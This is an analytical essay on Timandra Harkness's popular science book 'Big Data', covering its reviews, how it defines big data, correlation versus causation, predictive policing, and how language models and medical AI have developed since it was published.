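# Timandra Harkness's "Big Data: Does Size Matter?" (2016): its arguments, its reviews and how they have aged

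## The book, its definition of big data and its reviews

*Big Data: Does Size Matter?* is a popular science book by Timandra Harkness, a British writer, broadcaster and comedian. It explains to non-specialists how people came to collect and analyse very large sets of records, what businesses, scientists and political parties do with them, and how much privacy the rest of us may lose as a result. Bloomsbury Sigma, Bloomsbury's popular science imprint, published it in Britain on 2 June 2016, according to Harkness's page for the book. The American edition followed that summer, but the exact day is unclear. NetGalley, which supplies reviewers with advance copies, lists 12 July, and Kirkus Reviews gives 1 August. The paperback came out on 29 June 2017, according to Schweitzer Online.

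Harkness had performed comedy about science and mathematics since the end of the twentieth century. In 2010 she and Matt Parker, who bills himself as a stand-up mathematician, wrote and performed *Your Days Are Numbered: The Maths of Death*, which sold out at the Edinburgh Fringe and then toured Britain and Australia. For BBC Radio 4 she presented *Data, Data Everywhere*, co-presented *FutureProofing* and reported for *The Human Zoo*, a series on social psychology. She told the review site Popular Science Books in 2016 that she was also taking a mathematics and statistics degree with the Open University in her spare time. In the same interview she traced the book to about five years of work and an initial unease about statistics, which had suddenly become fashionable and acquired an "almost mystical status". Big data looked to her like a continuation of that trend with a bigger marketing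 budget.

The publisher emphasises Harkness's comedy over her study of statistics, describing her as someone who "writes comedy, not computer code". The promise on her page, "If you can read a newspaper, you can read this book", fairly describes whom the book is for, and several of the complaints come from people who wanted something else.

Delaware Library's record of the first edition of *Big data* lists ten chapters and an appendix. Part One, "What is it? Where did it come from?", runs from the earliest tallies to computing. Part Two, "What has big data ever done for us?", has chapters on business, science, society and democracy. Part Three, "Big ideas?", covers surveillance, profiling (using data about a person to infer traits or predict behaviour) and the question in the tenth chapter's title, whether you are a data point or a human being. The appendix gives advice on keeping your data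 private.

The added chapter is Chapter 11, "Even Bigger Data". According to Mind Tools' audio summary of *Big Data*, made for a management training site, Harkness concedes there that updating a book on this subject is a fool's errand, then discusses the 2016 American presidential election and Brexit referendum. Kaul (2019), reviewing *Big Data* in the *Journal of Scientometric Research*, notes that the chapter also covers medicine, including the use of IBM's Watson software to analyse cancer cases.

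### What counts as big data

Data are recorded items of information, such as measurements, purchases, words or images, and a data point is one such item. Harkness prefers the singular, "data is", treating the word as a collective noun for data points. She also calls a person a "data point" when an institution considers only what is recorded about them. Big data means large, linked and often automatically collected records that computers analyse for patterns. Harkness's wording, quoted by Kirkus, is "Routinely collected, stored, shared, linked together and analysed".

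Machine learning is the usual way to do that analysis at scale. The program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them by hand. A spam filter, for example, learns from thousands of sorted emails which combinations of words tend to indicate junk. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, each transforming the output of the one before.

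Harkness builds up to her definition through history, starting some 30,000 years ago with a wolf bone into which somebody cut 57 notches. She returns to the bone repeatedly in the book. It is a good first example because it holds the bare minimum of data, one mark for one thing. Nobody now knows what the notches counted, so it also shows how little use a count is without a label.

The next example is the Domesday Book. William the Conqueror sent inspectors across England to find out what there was and who held it, so that he could tax accurately. Mind Tools' retelling uses it to show how slow gathering data once was, and says the work was still incomplete when William died "20 years later". The 20 years must run from the Norman Conquest of 1066, because the survey began only about a year before his death. The survey was also fast. Oxford University Press's *Getting Domesday done* (2021) describes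 research on its earliest surviving manuscript, which found that the first draft took about 100 days. Officials then checked and reorganised the information in three further stages, producing several documents for particular fiscal and political purposes, including Domesday Book. University of Oxford's *Author of William the Conqueror's 'Medieval Big Data' project revealed* (2025) describes a later study by the historian Stephen Baxter and colleagues, which treats the survey as an exercise in governmental control that went well beyond raising tax.

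This strengthens Harkness's comparison. One body of returns that clerks rearrange several times, for several uses, is much closer to what she means by big data than a single tax roll, which is just a long list.

The second chapter, "Death and Taxes. And Babies.", deals with records of deaths and with censuses. A later article by Harkness (2020) shows how a death register can be turned into statistics. From the seventeenth century, Londoners could buy bills of mortality, penny sheets that listed deaths by parish and cause. Readers used them to see whether plague was getting near their homes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *People Have Been Using Big Data Since the 1600s*. Harkness describes how John Graunt, who published a study of the bills shortly before the Great Plague of 1665, used them to compare two earlier epidemics. The bills recorded 35,417 plague deaths in 1625 and 30,561 in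 1603, so 1625 looks worse. But London was growing throughout the period, so Graunt compared plague deaths with all deaths, which numbered 51,758 in 1625 and 37,294 in 1603. Plague accounted for about 68% of deaths in 1625 and 82% in 1603, so 1603 was worse by that measure.

Censuses created pressure to mechanise data processing. Jim Razinha, a reader who reviewed *Big Data* at length on Goodreads, singles out the census as the biggest driver in Harkness's history. He mentions her account of the first American census as a way to share out the burden of the War of Independence. According to *Dealing with Big Data* (Blanke and Prescott, 2016), clerks were still transcribing the 1880 census nine years later. For the 1890 census, Herman Hollerith, a census employee, proposed punched cards. An operator made holes that stood for, say, the number of people in a family, and an electro-mechanical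 machine sorted the cards to give statistics on family size. Harkness says the idea of the punched card came from looms, which used punched paper to encode patterns in cloth. From there her third chapter, "Thinking Machines", moves towards the computer. The people it discusses include Charles Babbage, Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing, whose wartime codebreaking Kirkus mentions.

Razinha also notes the distinction between large data and big data, which is central to the definition. In his paraphrase, large data is a lot of one kind of information, used as its collectors intended. Big data is everything one can think of collecting, kept because cheap storage makes it possible, and searched later for relationships nobody anticipated.

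Most definitions of big data rest instead on three Vs: volume (how much), variety (how many types) and velocity (how fast one can process it). Harkness offers the acronym DATA. DataIQ's *D is for dimensions in big data* gives her explanation of only the first two letters. D is for dimensions, which means bringing together data from different areas to see how they might correlate. Her example is a neurologist who matched patients' brain scans to their addresses, and the addresses to local weather. This let him ask whether the amount of sun patients got was linked to the progress of their multiple sclerosis. The first A is for automatic. Her example is Strava, an app that automatically collects times and distances from runners' and cyclists' watches and phones and turns them into rankings and maps.

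The three Vs describe the load on the computer, while Harkness's D and A describe where the records came from and what somebody has joined them to. Her criteria are more useful if your worry is what strangers can learn about you. A few thousand brain scans would hardly count as big data by volume, but they qualify on dimensions. The drawback is a vague boundary, because almost any two datasets can be linked. By this test, a spreadsheet with a postcode column is some way towards being big data.

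### The Large Hadron Collider and a figure that cannot be right

For sheer volume Harkness went to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) drives two beams of particles in opposite directions round a 27-kilometre ring and makes them collide, and detectors record what flies out. CERN's *Key Facts and Figures* (2018) compares the detectors to digital cameras that take 40 million pictures a second. No computer system can record all of that, so filters throw most of it away at once and keep about 1,000 pictures a second, or one in 40,000. More than 170 data centres in 42 countries share the work on what is left. (Mind Tools has 170 centres in 40 countries, which is near enough.)

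Mind Tools also puts one day's experimental data at 30 million gigabytes. That is 30 petabytes, far too high for a day's stored data. CERN's fact sheet for the run that began in 2015 gives more than 30 petabytes *a year*. Bob Jones, a CERN project manager, used the same yearly figure in a talk, and CIO's report on it, *Computing power behind Large Hadron Collider*, gave the figure as 30 million gigabytes.

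The other published numbers agree with the yearly reading. CERN (2017) reported 49 petabytes of LHC data for 2016 from about 7.5 million seconds of running, or roughly 6.5 gigabytes a second, close to the 6 that CIO reported from Jones's talk. A full day at that rate would yield a little over half a petabyte, about a fiftieth of Mind Tools' figure. The 30 petabytes a day doesn't fit the unfiltered data either, because CERN puts that at about one petabyte a second, which would reach 30 petabytes in half a minute. *CERN hits one exabyte of stored experimental data from the LHC* (Harris, 2025) reported that the laboratory had gathered 1,000 petabytes from the machine after more than 15 years, a total it would have reached in about five weeks at 30 petabytes a day.

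Somewhere between CERN and the podcast, a yearly figure became a daily one, and the error may well be Mind Tools' own. The book's publicity gives a different figure, 40 million megabytes a second, which Kaul repeats. That is 40 terabytes a second, one twenty-fifth of CERN's petabyte a second, probably because the two were measured at different stages of the electronics.

The collider is a slightly odd example of big data in Harkness's sense. It produces an enormous volume of data at great speed, and the collection is almost entirely automatic. But physicists built it to answer particular questions about particles, and they discard nearly everything that does not look relevant. The neurologist is a better example of what was new about big data, because he used weather records that had not been collected to answer his question.

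### What reviewers and readers made of it

The professional reviews were favourable and mostly short. Publishers Weekly, reviewing *Big Data* (2016) before publication, praised Harkness's choice of examples, including a planned global database of insects to help fight malaria and the data that the dating app Tinder gathers on its users. The reviewer found the treatment of privacy "balanced and thoughtful" and liked the jokes. Kirkus called the book "A readable guide for the non–IT set" and saw serious concern beneath the light style. The Chemistry World reviewer found it "incredibly easy to read" and said that Harkness's picture of intelligent marketing as a kind of personal butler had made targeted advertising seem somewhat less creepy.

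The science writer Brian Clegg gave *Big Data* five stars in his review for Popular Science Books. He wrote that he distrusts authors who pose as wide-eyed outsiders, but he thought Harkness clearly knew the subject. He had reservations, notably that in the part on the misuse of data she interviews only people who are suspicious of it. Kaul, reviewing the book three years after the others, recommends it as a first read but warns that anyone who wants to work with big data will need further books. Mind Tools credits Harkness with balancing enthusiasm and concern, and expects much of the content to be familiar to anyone who has dipped into the subject.

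These reviews are useful evidence that the book is clear but weak evidence that it is right, because the reviewers mostly describe its claims without checking them. Clegg comes closest to an argument when he objects that Harkness assumes smart meters benefit customers, when they do more to help electricity companies impose complicated tariffs.

The paperback's cover, as reproduced by the Norwegian bookseller Akademika, carries praise from the mathematician Hannah Fry, from Matt Parker, who was Harkness's partner in the 2010 stage show, and from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who calls her "suitably sceptical of the hype about data analytics". Publishers choose such lines to sell books and leave out any reservations. The cover quotes the last sentence of Clegg's review, "A brilliant guide to our brave new world", but omits the reservations in the paragraphs before it.

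Ordinary readers were less enthusiastic. In February 2026 Goodreads showed 225 ratings: 35 of five stars, 81 of four, 91 of three, 15 of two and 3 of one. The mean was about 3.6 and the most common rating was three stars. Few of those who rated the book disliked it strongly. They are not a random sample of its readers, because they all use Goodreads, read enough to form an opinion and chose to record it. At least two of the reviewers also had free copies. A random sample of 225 readers would give a mean accurate to about a tenth of a star either way, but more ratings of the same kind would reduce only that margin of error, not the bias. The site also includes Clegg's review, so it is not wholly separate from the press. The 33 written comments are more informative than the average because the same complaints recur in them.

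Several reviewers criticised the jokes. Clegg found the humour in the footnotes hard work, especially the running count of cups of tea that Harkness drank while writing. Mind Tools calls some of the humour heavy-handed and found the notes on British and American English tiresome. On Goodreads, one reader was irritated throughout, another enjoyed the jokes as gloriously bad, and a third winced at a quip that Turing "clearly never had children", because the British state had him chemically castrated for homosexuality. Much of this is a matter of taste, but people who recommend the book make the same criticism as people who gave up on it, so it is probably sound. Beginners don't especially need footnotes that interrupt an explanation without adding to it. Two readers say the jokes become less frequent later in the book.

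Clegg complains that he looked up mosquitoes and airships in the index and found neither, though they feature together in one of the book's most striking cases, a scheme to monitor disease-carrying insects from the air. Razinha's copy had no index, but it was an advance copy with a placeholder, and library records confirm that the finished book has one. Clegg's criticism is fair because the book is for newcomers, who are likely to remember the airship but not which chapter it was in.

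The missing references are the more serious fault. Razinha saw no list of sources in his advance copy and no space left for one. The finished book seems to lack one too. The record for *Big data* in CiNii, a Japanese library catalogue, mentions an index but no bibliography, and the published tables of contents go straight from the appendix to the acknowledgements. In Razinha's example of the harm, Harkness quotes an Oakland activist on a white paper from the "Monterey Naval Academy", which Razinha happened to know is the Naval Postgraduate School. Most of her intended readers would not know this and would have no note to follow. Experts can often spot a wrong name or a "day" that should be a "year", but beginners depend on the references, so the chatty style is no excuse for leaving them out.

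The remaining criticism is that the book is thin. Kaul says that it gives no details on how to handle big data, and a Goodreads reader who wanted algorithms and a list of skills to master was disappointed. This is unfair to a book whose publicity says it requires only the ability to read a newspaper. One reader found "Thinking Machines" too technical, and a self-described "tech" welcomed a view from outside the trade. A different version of the complaint is harder to dismiss. Brian Lavis, who liked the book and thought it right for people with little knowledge, felt that it confirmed their suspicions about being tracked without fully explaining how the tracking works. Another reader, Keenan, called the interviews wasted opportunities and complained that Harkness got inside CERN but reported little more than that it has lots of data and lots of cables.

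## Correlation, causation and predicting what people do

When Harkness was writing, some enthusiasts held that enough data would make it unnecessary to look for causes. Anderson (2008), then the editor of *Wired*, gave the most quoted version of this claim in *End of Theory*. He argued that the scientific habit of proposing and testing models was becoming obsolete, because computers could now search petabytes of records for patterns without a hypothesis. "Correlation is enough," he wrote. A correlation is two things varying together, whether or not one causes the other.

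His best example was the geneticist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and then from the air. Venter found thousands of unknown species without learning what they looked like or how they lived. For each he had only a genetic sequence unlike any other in the database. But to call that a new species you need a theory that species differ in their DNA and that this much difference is enough. *The End of Theory* (2008), a post on the blog Earning My Turns, made the general point within days that the algorithms contain statistical models, and that without those constraints the "patterns" would be mere coincidences.

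A set of 1,000 unrelated measurements contains 499,500 pairs, and at the usual one-in-twenty threshold about 25,000 of those pairs will look related by chance. Joining datasets, which is central to Harkness's definition of big data, adds measurements per person and so produces more of these false correlations, although having records on more people makes them weaker.

Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger, in *The Rise of Big Data* (2013), made a more careful case. They agree that knowing causes is desirable, but argue that causes are often very hard to establish and that big data can be used to answer "what, not why, and often that's good enough". Their most persuasive example is fire inspection in New York, where the city had 200 inspectors for 25,000 complaints a year about overcrowded buildings. Analysts combined records from 19 agencies on all 900,000 buildings, compared them with five years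 of fires and used the results to decide which complaints were urgent. The share of inspections that led to an order to vacate rose from 13% to 70%. One predictor was a permit for exterior brickwork, which went with a lower risk of severe fire, and the analysts didn't need to know why to use it.

This worked because the city only wanted to know where to send its inspectors. The correlation would have been a poor guide if the city had tried to prevent fires by making every landlord renew the brickwork. Perhaps careful owners look after both their walls and their wiring, in which case new bricks would not make a careless owner's wiring safer. Carefulness would then be a confounder, a third factor that influences two others and so makes them vary together.

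Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's book blurs this distinction. In a passage quoted in Tom Peters's *From Outraged to Open-minded* (2013), they imagine medical records in which cancer patients who take aspirin and orange juice go into remission, and suggest that the exact cause may matter less than the fact that the patients lived. Doctors can often use a treatment without knowing how it works, but they need to know that it caused the remission. Patients who are getting better anyway may just have more appetite for orange juice.

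Harkness describes a looser form of the same faith in *Big Data and Big Laughs*, a 2020 interview on the Stats + Stories podcast. She recalls asking the American scholar Christine Rosen to define big data. Rosen answered that it's an oracle, which people expect to give them all the answers.

### Sunshine and multiple sclerosis

The case of the neurologist who matched brain scans to the weather is a good test of how much a correlation can tell you. Harkness, who names him in the podcast as Paul Matthews, says he wanted to know whether sunshine was linked to the progression of the illness, but she gives no result.

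It was a sensible question. Multiple sclerosis, an inflammatory disease of the brain and spinal cord, is more common further from the equator. Butzkueven, Ponsonby and colleagues (2023), in *Vitamin D did not reduce multiple sclerosis disease activity*, summarise the evidence that people with little exposure to sunlight, or little vitamin D in their blood, are more likely to develop it. Skin makes vitamin D in sunlight, so people who get less sun tend to have less of the vitamin. Some of the studies used blood taken well before the first symptoms, which makes it unlikely that the illness caused the deficiency by keeping people indoors. People whose genes give them more vitamin D also get the disease less often. This evidence concerns who develops multiple sclerosis, though, and Matthews was asking how it progresses in people who already have it.

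If the linked records did show slower progression in sunny postcodes, the reason might be that patients there are richer or younger, smoke less, or live near hospitals that start treatment sooner. The weather at an address is also a crude measure of how much sun a person gets, since an office worker in Brighton may get less than a gardener in Glasgow. Razinha complained in his Goodreads review that Harkness's uses of postcodes ignore people moving house. That is a problem here because multiple sclerosis develops over decades and may lead patients to move. Statisticians can adjust only for recorded confounders, such as smoking.

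A different comparison can reverse the correlation. Wardle, Pickersgill and colleagues (2017), in *Seasonal variation in multiple sclerosis relapse*, followed 2,076 patients between 2005 and 2014 and recorded 3,902 relapses. Relapses were slightly more common in months with more sunshine (an odds ratio of 1.08). A researcher who compared only months might therefore advise patients to avoid the sun, the opposite of what a comparison between places would suggest. Heat can bring back old symptoms without new damage, which could explain a summer peak. The peak may also reflect how relapses are recorded, since an earlier abstract with the same title (2010) reported it among patients at a clinic but not among those who answered a questionnaire.

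A randomised trial avoids confounding, including by factors nobody has thought of, because chance decides who receives the treatment. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to different weather, so they have mostly tested vitamin D instead.

The results conflict. Two early trials, SOLAR and CHOLINE, gave vitamin D to patients already taking the drug interferon beta, and neither found a significant difference in its main outcome. Butzkueven and colleagues then tested vitamin D alone in 199 people in Australia and New Zealand who had just had a first attack of the kind that often leads to multiple sclerosis. Over 48 weeks, 54% of those on placebo had a relapse or a new lesion on a brain scan, compared with 51%, 65% and 63% of those who took 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 units a day. None of the differences was statistically significant.

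D-Lay MS, a French trial, found a benefit from vitamin D. Thouvenot, Laplaud and colleagues, in *High-Dose Vitamin D in Clinically Isolated Syndrome Typical of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025), gave similar patients either 100,000 units every two weeks or a placebo for up to two years, and analysed 303 of them. New disease activity appeared in 60.3% of the vitamin D group and 74.1% of the placebo group, after a median of 432 days and 224 days respectively. Doctors would have to treat about seven patients to spare one new activity over two years. Most of the benefit showed up on scans. Relapses, which patients notice, occurred in 17.9% of the vitamin D group and 21.8% of the placebo group, a difference that could easily be chance.

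Dose alone does not explain why the trials disagree. The French dose averages about 7,100 units a day, between the two higher doses in the Australasian trial. But the Australasian trial was shorter and had about 50 people in each group, compared with about 150 in the French trial. The French team also excluded people who already had high levels of vitamin D. Both results are compatible with a modest benefit. A 2026 review, *From Association to Action*, concludes that no vitamin D regimen yet has enough evidence behind it to be recommended as a treatment for the disease itself.

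None of these trials answers Matthews's question. According to the review, vitamin D and ultraviolet light shouldn't be treated as interchangeable, because they may affect the disease by different biological routes. Sunlight might help in some other way even if the capsules had failed every time, and the capsules could work even if sunshine is irrelevant to the pattern in the postcodes. To test sunlight itself, researchers would have to give randomly chosen patients measured doses of ultraviolet light.

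### Processed meat and the missing baseline

Even where a cause is real, a headline can make its effect sound much bigger than it is. Harkness cites Cancer Research UK's statement that the heaviest eaters of processed meat were about 17% more likely to get bowel cancer. That figure is the relative increase in risk, whereas the absolute increase is how many more people in a hundred are affected. According to Razinha's account of the passage, the normal rate is 6% and the increase takes it only to 6.5%, but a 17% increase on 6% would take it to about 7%.

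The mistake is in the baseline, because the 17% compares people who eat the most processed meat with those who eat the least, while 6% is roughly the rate for everybody. In October 2015, Cancer Research UK put the lifetime risk at about 61 in 1,000 for the British population and about 56 in 1,000 for those who ate the least. Adding 17% to 56 gives about 66, which is 10 more cases in every 1,000 people, or one in 100.

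So 6.5% is close to the right figure for the heaviest eaters, but it should be compared with 5.6%. Going from 6.1% to 6.6% is an increase of only 8%, because the 6.1% average already includes people who eat a lot of bacon. The slip may be Harkness's or Razinha's. Her broader point still holds, since "17 per cent" sounds much worse than "one more person in a hundred".

Razinha gives a similar example from his own work. A vendor offered to cut inefficiency by 30% in a system that was already 97% efficient, which would have raised its efficiency by about one percentage point.

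A small absolute risk can still matter to a government. If eating that much processed meat causes one extra case of bowel cancer per hundred people, there will be 10,000 extra cases among a million people who eat it. But nobody can predict who those 10,000 will be, or even tell them apart afterwards from the 56,000 who would have had bowel cancer anyway.

### Laplace's demon

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position and motion of every atom and all the laws of nature, and could calculate everything that would ever happen. Later writers called it Laplace's demon. Mind Tools describes it as an entity that runs the universe, but Laplace's intellect only calculates what will happen.

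Harkness quotes Laplace's opening, which calls the present state of the universe "the effect of its past and the cause of its future". Goodreads reviewers quote her as objecting that if the past settles everything to come, "that leaves no room for us to make choices". Razinha thinks this misreads Laplace, and that Laplace said only that the past produced the present and did not mean to exclude free will or random factors.

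Harkness read Laplace correctly. If the past caused the present and the present causes the future, the past determines the future. Laplace goes on to say that for the imagined intellect now called his demon, "nothing would be uncertain", in a passage that Binns quotes in an essay on profiling. Just before introducing it, he denies that even the freest will can act without a motive that determines it. Razinha is right on a related point, that Laplace did not expect people to predict like this. Binns describes the demon as an impossible ideal and contrasts it with a second, pragmatic model of prediction. Laplace introduces the demon at the start of an essay on probability, which people need because they lack the demon's knowledge.

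The objection is weaker than it looks. Many philosophers hold that a choice can have causes and still be a choice, as long as the person's own reasons are among them. Predicting a choice correctly doesn't stop it from being a choice either: you still choose the curry even if your friends know you will order it.

A better argument, which the Goodreads reader Daniela D. takes to be Harkness's real point, is that algorithms work only from historical data, while people can do something new. This argument doesn't depend on free will. A program that learned from last year's behaviour will go wrong if circumstances change, or if people change their behaviour because of the prediction. Dupuy (2018), in *Science without Philosophy*, discusses the extreme case, in which a prediction prevents the event it predicts. If police stop a murder because a computer forecast it, the forecast looks false, and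 nobody could tell it from a false alarm using the records alone.

### From group rates to one person's crime

Predicting how many people in a large group will do something is usually much easier than predicting which of them will. Harkness illustrates this point in the podcast by saying that even if the data show that more boys than girls behave in some way, she should not assume that every boy she meets does.

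Homicide is hard to predict because it is so rare. The Pennsylvania Gazette, the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine, gives figures for Philadelphia in 2006, when the city's probation and parole department was supervising 52,000 people. Police arrested 53 of them for homicide, about one in 980. Even a very good program, one that identified 90% of those 53 in advance and wrongly flagged only 10% of everybody else, would flag 48 people correctly and about 5,200 wrongly. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flagged would go on to be arrested for homicide. Although the same group's risk of being murdered was 20 times the national rate, the absolute risk was about one in 950.

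Harkness was worried about this sort of forecasting. According to Kirkus, she describes a society that can estimate a person's chance of future involvement in homicide from the police records of friends and acquaintances. Kirkus does not name a city, but the most likely match is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which began in 2013. Its first version ranked people largely by whether police had arrested them with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a person. "Involvement" included being shot as well as shooting someone. American Scientist's *Beyond Data-Driven Policing* describes a "heat list" of 1,400 young men, ranked by their risk of violence.

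A person's acquaintances may well help to predict violence. This could be because feuds spread from friend to friend, because people at high risk seek each other out, or because they all live on the same dangerous streets. The explanation matters for preventing shootings, though not for ranking people by risk, because mediation might end a feud but would do little to make a dangerous street safer.

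Chicago planned for social workers to reach people on the list before any violence occurred. Morris (2016) reports in *Predictive Policing Did Nothing to Prevent Violence in Chicago* that a team led by Jessica Saunders, a criminologist at the RAND Corporation, judged the early programme a failure. The team compared the 426 people on the pilot list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. Officers seem to have used the list to look for suspects after shootings.

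The comparison group makes this evidence useful because it deals with Dupuy's problem. If the programme had been preventing shootings, the listed people should have fared better than the others. But RAND mainly tested what the police did with the forecast, so the ranking could have been accurate even if the programme was useless.

Chicago carried on anyway, and the law professor Andrew Ferguson told Chicago magazine that the city was "tripling down" on predictive policing while other cities were more cautious. The police department retired the list in November 2019. Two months later the city's inspector general criticised the programme for unreliable scores and for counting arrests that had not led to convictions.

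Forecasts about places avoid some of these problems. The NESS, a science blog, describes a later Chicago model that could forecast a spike in crime over the coming week in an area about 1,000 feet square, but not the robbery of a particular shop. This is again a rate for a group, and police can act on it without accusing anyone in advance.

But the records can still mislead, as Life & Letters (2020), a University of Texas magazine, explains in an article on the sociologist Sarah Brayne's study of the Los Angeles police. If two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences but police patrol the first twice as heavily, they might make 20 arrests there and 10 in the second. Software that learns from arrests will then recommend sending even more officers to the first, where they will make more arrests. Those arrests seem to confirm the forecast, although both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime.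 Victims' reports are less vulnerable to this loop than arrest records because they depend less on where the police are.

Legislators have drawn a similar line between people and places. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime, and this ban does not cover forecasts about places.

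The Act does not bind Britain, where the government has worked on both kinds. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study, first called the Homicide Prediction Project, which used official records to look for people at greater risk of committing murder. The ministry said the study was for research only. That August the government announced an initial £4 million towards a map of where crime is likely to happen, due by 2030. The map is to draw on police, council and social services data, including the behaviour of known offenders, so its forecasts about places will rely partly on data about particular people.

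## Machine learning and the case for human judgment

Most software that forecasts crimes or sorts patients uses machine learning, an idea Harkness traces to a paper Alan Turing published in 1950. The law firm Freshfields reprints her account from *Big Data*, probably from the chapter "Thinking Machines", in *AI regulation* on its website. In Turing's example, a mother wants Tommy to call at the cobbler's every morning until her shoes are ready. She can ask him each day, or pin up a notice in the hall with instructions to call, and to destroy the notice once he has the shoes. The notice is an algorithm, an ordered set of instructions that can include an "if". Harkness jokes that Turing obviously had no children. The joke, which made a Goodreads reader wince, is about boys who ignore notices.

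Turing accepted that nobody could write instructions for every situation, and proposed a machine that would learn as a child does. Harkness was unimpressed by the progress since then. She wrote that a machine could have trouble telling a mug from a milk carton, and that getting one AI to switch between two types of task with human fluency was "still a monumental task". She added that nobody had instilled gratitude, or any other emotion, in a machine. The singularity is the idea that machines will design better machines until they outthink us, and she couldn't see "that we're any closer to achieving it than we were 50 years ago". These doubts are her own, and some of the people she met told her that superhuman machine intelligence already existed.

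The mug was a poor example even then. In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported a program that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with an error rate of 4.9%, compared with 5.1% for a person who had practised the task. An answer counted as correct if any of five guesses was right. But objects are easier to recognise in a clear photograph than on a cluttered draining board, and Harkness had in mind a robot that must act on what it sees.

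Her doubt about machines switching between tasks has proved wrong, at least for work on a screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a single model that fills in forms, updates customer records, researches online, analyses scientific data and builds websites. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes a task. These results don't test her other example, a robot that can both pour tea and climb stairs.

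Harkness has changed her view too. In a 2026 UnHerd article, she writes that AI is starting to show a capacity "not for consciousness, but for agency", because it seems to find its own way to complete a simple task. She still thinks it unlikely that even a superintelligent AI could end all human life.

### Language and irony

Razinha attributes this line in *Big Data* to Harkness: "Irony is one of these things that it's hard for a computer to get." But an interviewee may well have said it. "One of these things that" sounds more like speech than writing, and Razinha complains that the punctuation of his advance copy made it hard to tell Harkness's voice from her interviewees'. Harkness probably agreed with the line anyway, since Razinha describes her as sceptical that a computer could truly understand language.

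It was a fair description of the software of the time. Whether "lovely weather" is ironic depends on the weather, and *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent* (2014) found that people consistently relied on context to judge whether a comment was ironic. The standard "bag-of-words" method, which records which words occur but not their order, failed on the comments where people had needed more context.

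A language model learns differently:

1. Software cuts a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. The model processes a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability.
3. The training program looks up the token that really came next and calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 10% costs 2.3, and one of 50% costs only 0.7.
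4. It then changes the model's internal numbers slightly, so that the penalty would have been smaller, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens.

Developers then train the model further, using examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own answers.

A language model can learn to handle irony without anyone writing a rule for it. If a character says "Lovely weather" while wringing out her socks, the next sentence is more likely to be a complaint than a plan for a picnic, and a model that uses the detail about the socks will incur a smaller penalty in training. Training therefore rewards the use of context, which word-counting ignored. The sceptics of 2016 were right that the meaning isn't in the separate words, but much of it turned out to be recoverable from the surrounding text.

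A 2024 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on tests that included recognising irony. GPT-4 did better than the human participants at recognising ironic remarks in short stories, while the older GPT-3.5 did worse. Short stories are easier than a text message from a friend because they supply the context. A joke in a text message may depend on something that happened last summer, and people who don't know the sender often miss such jokes too.

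In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of Turing's test in which each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a persona, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. They took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time. Harkness describes ELIZA, a 1960s program, as the first with even a remote chance of passing. The conversations lasted only five minutes, but GPT-4.5's result goes well beyond what she expected.

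It is harder to say whether such a model understands anything. Razinha pointed out in 2016 that communicating is not necessarily the same as understanding. Kesting (2025), in *Large Language Models, Parrots, and Children*, traces the habit of comparing these models with children partly to the Turing test. The comparison is loose, since a child learns from far fewer words, and among people and objects. Western Sydney University's *Irony machine* (2022) argues that *being* ironic requires consciousness, because the speaker must think one thing and say another. That may be right, but the line in *Big Data* was about whether a computer can get irony, and computers now often can.

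### Watson and the eye scans

The paperback's extra chapter describes two medical uses of this kind of software, which turned out very differently. Kaul mentions IBM's Watson helping to analyse cancer patients, and similar help with macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision.

Watson for Oncology took a patient's details and sorted the possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained it. Before the paperback appeared, University of Texas auditors had reported that the MD Anderson Cancer Center spent $62 million on a separate Watson project, which it then shelved. In 2018 the medical news site STAT published details of internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one test case, Watson suggested a drug that can cause serious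 bleeding for a patient who was already bleeding severely. IBM agreed to sell its Watson Health data business to an investment firm in January 2022.

Some results had looked good. At a hospital in Bengaluru, Watson's recommendations for 638 breast cancer patients agreed with those of the hospital's specialists in 93% of cases. But agreement with doctors doesn't show whether patients live longer, and a hospital that already has specialists gains little from software that repeats their advice. STAT reported that Watson was trained largely on hypothetical patients, so it learned a few doctors' preferences rather than which treatments had worked.

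Kaul does not name the eye project. The most likely candidate is the partnership between DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, announced in July 2016. Jeffrey De Fauw and colleagues published its results in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. One neural network mapped the tissues in a three-dimensional scan of the retina, and another used the map to recommend how urgently the patient should see a specialist. The second network was trained on 14,884 scans. On 997 new patients, its recommendations were right about 94% of the time. It matched the two best of eight clinicians who saw only the scans, and did better than the other six. When the clinicians also had the patients' notes and eye photographs, more of them matched it.

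De Fauw's team could check each answer against the eye diagnosis in the patient's later records. Hypothetical cancer patients have no later records, which probably explains much of the difference between the two projects.

The Moorfields test used stored scans, but a related program has worked in ordinary clinics. In April 2018 the American regulator authorised IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected the disease in 87% of those who had it and correctly cleared 91% of those who didn't.

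### Is human judgment more accurate?

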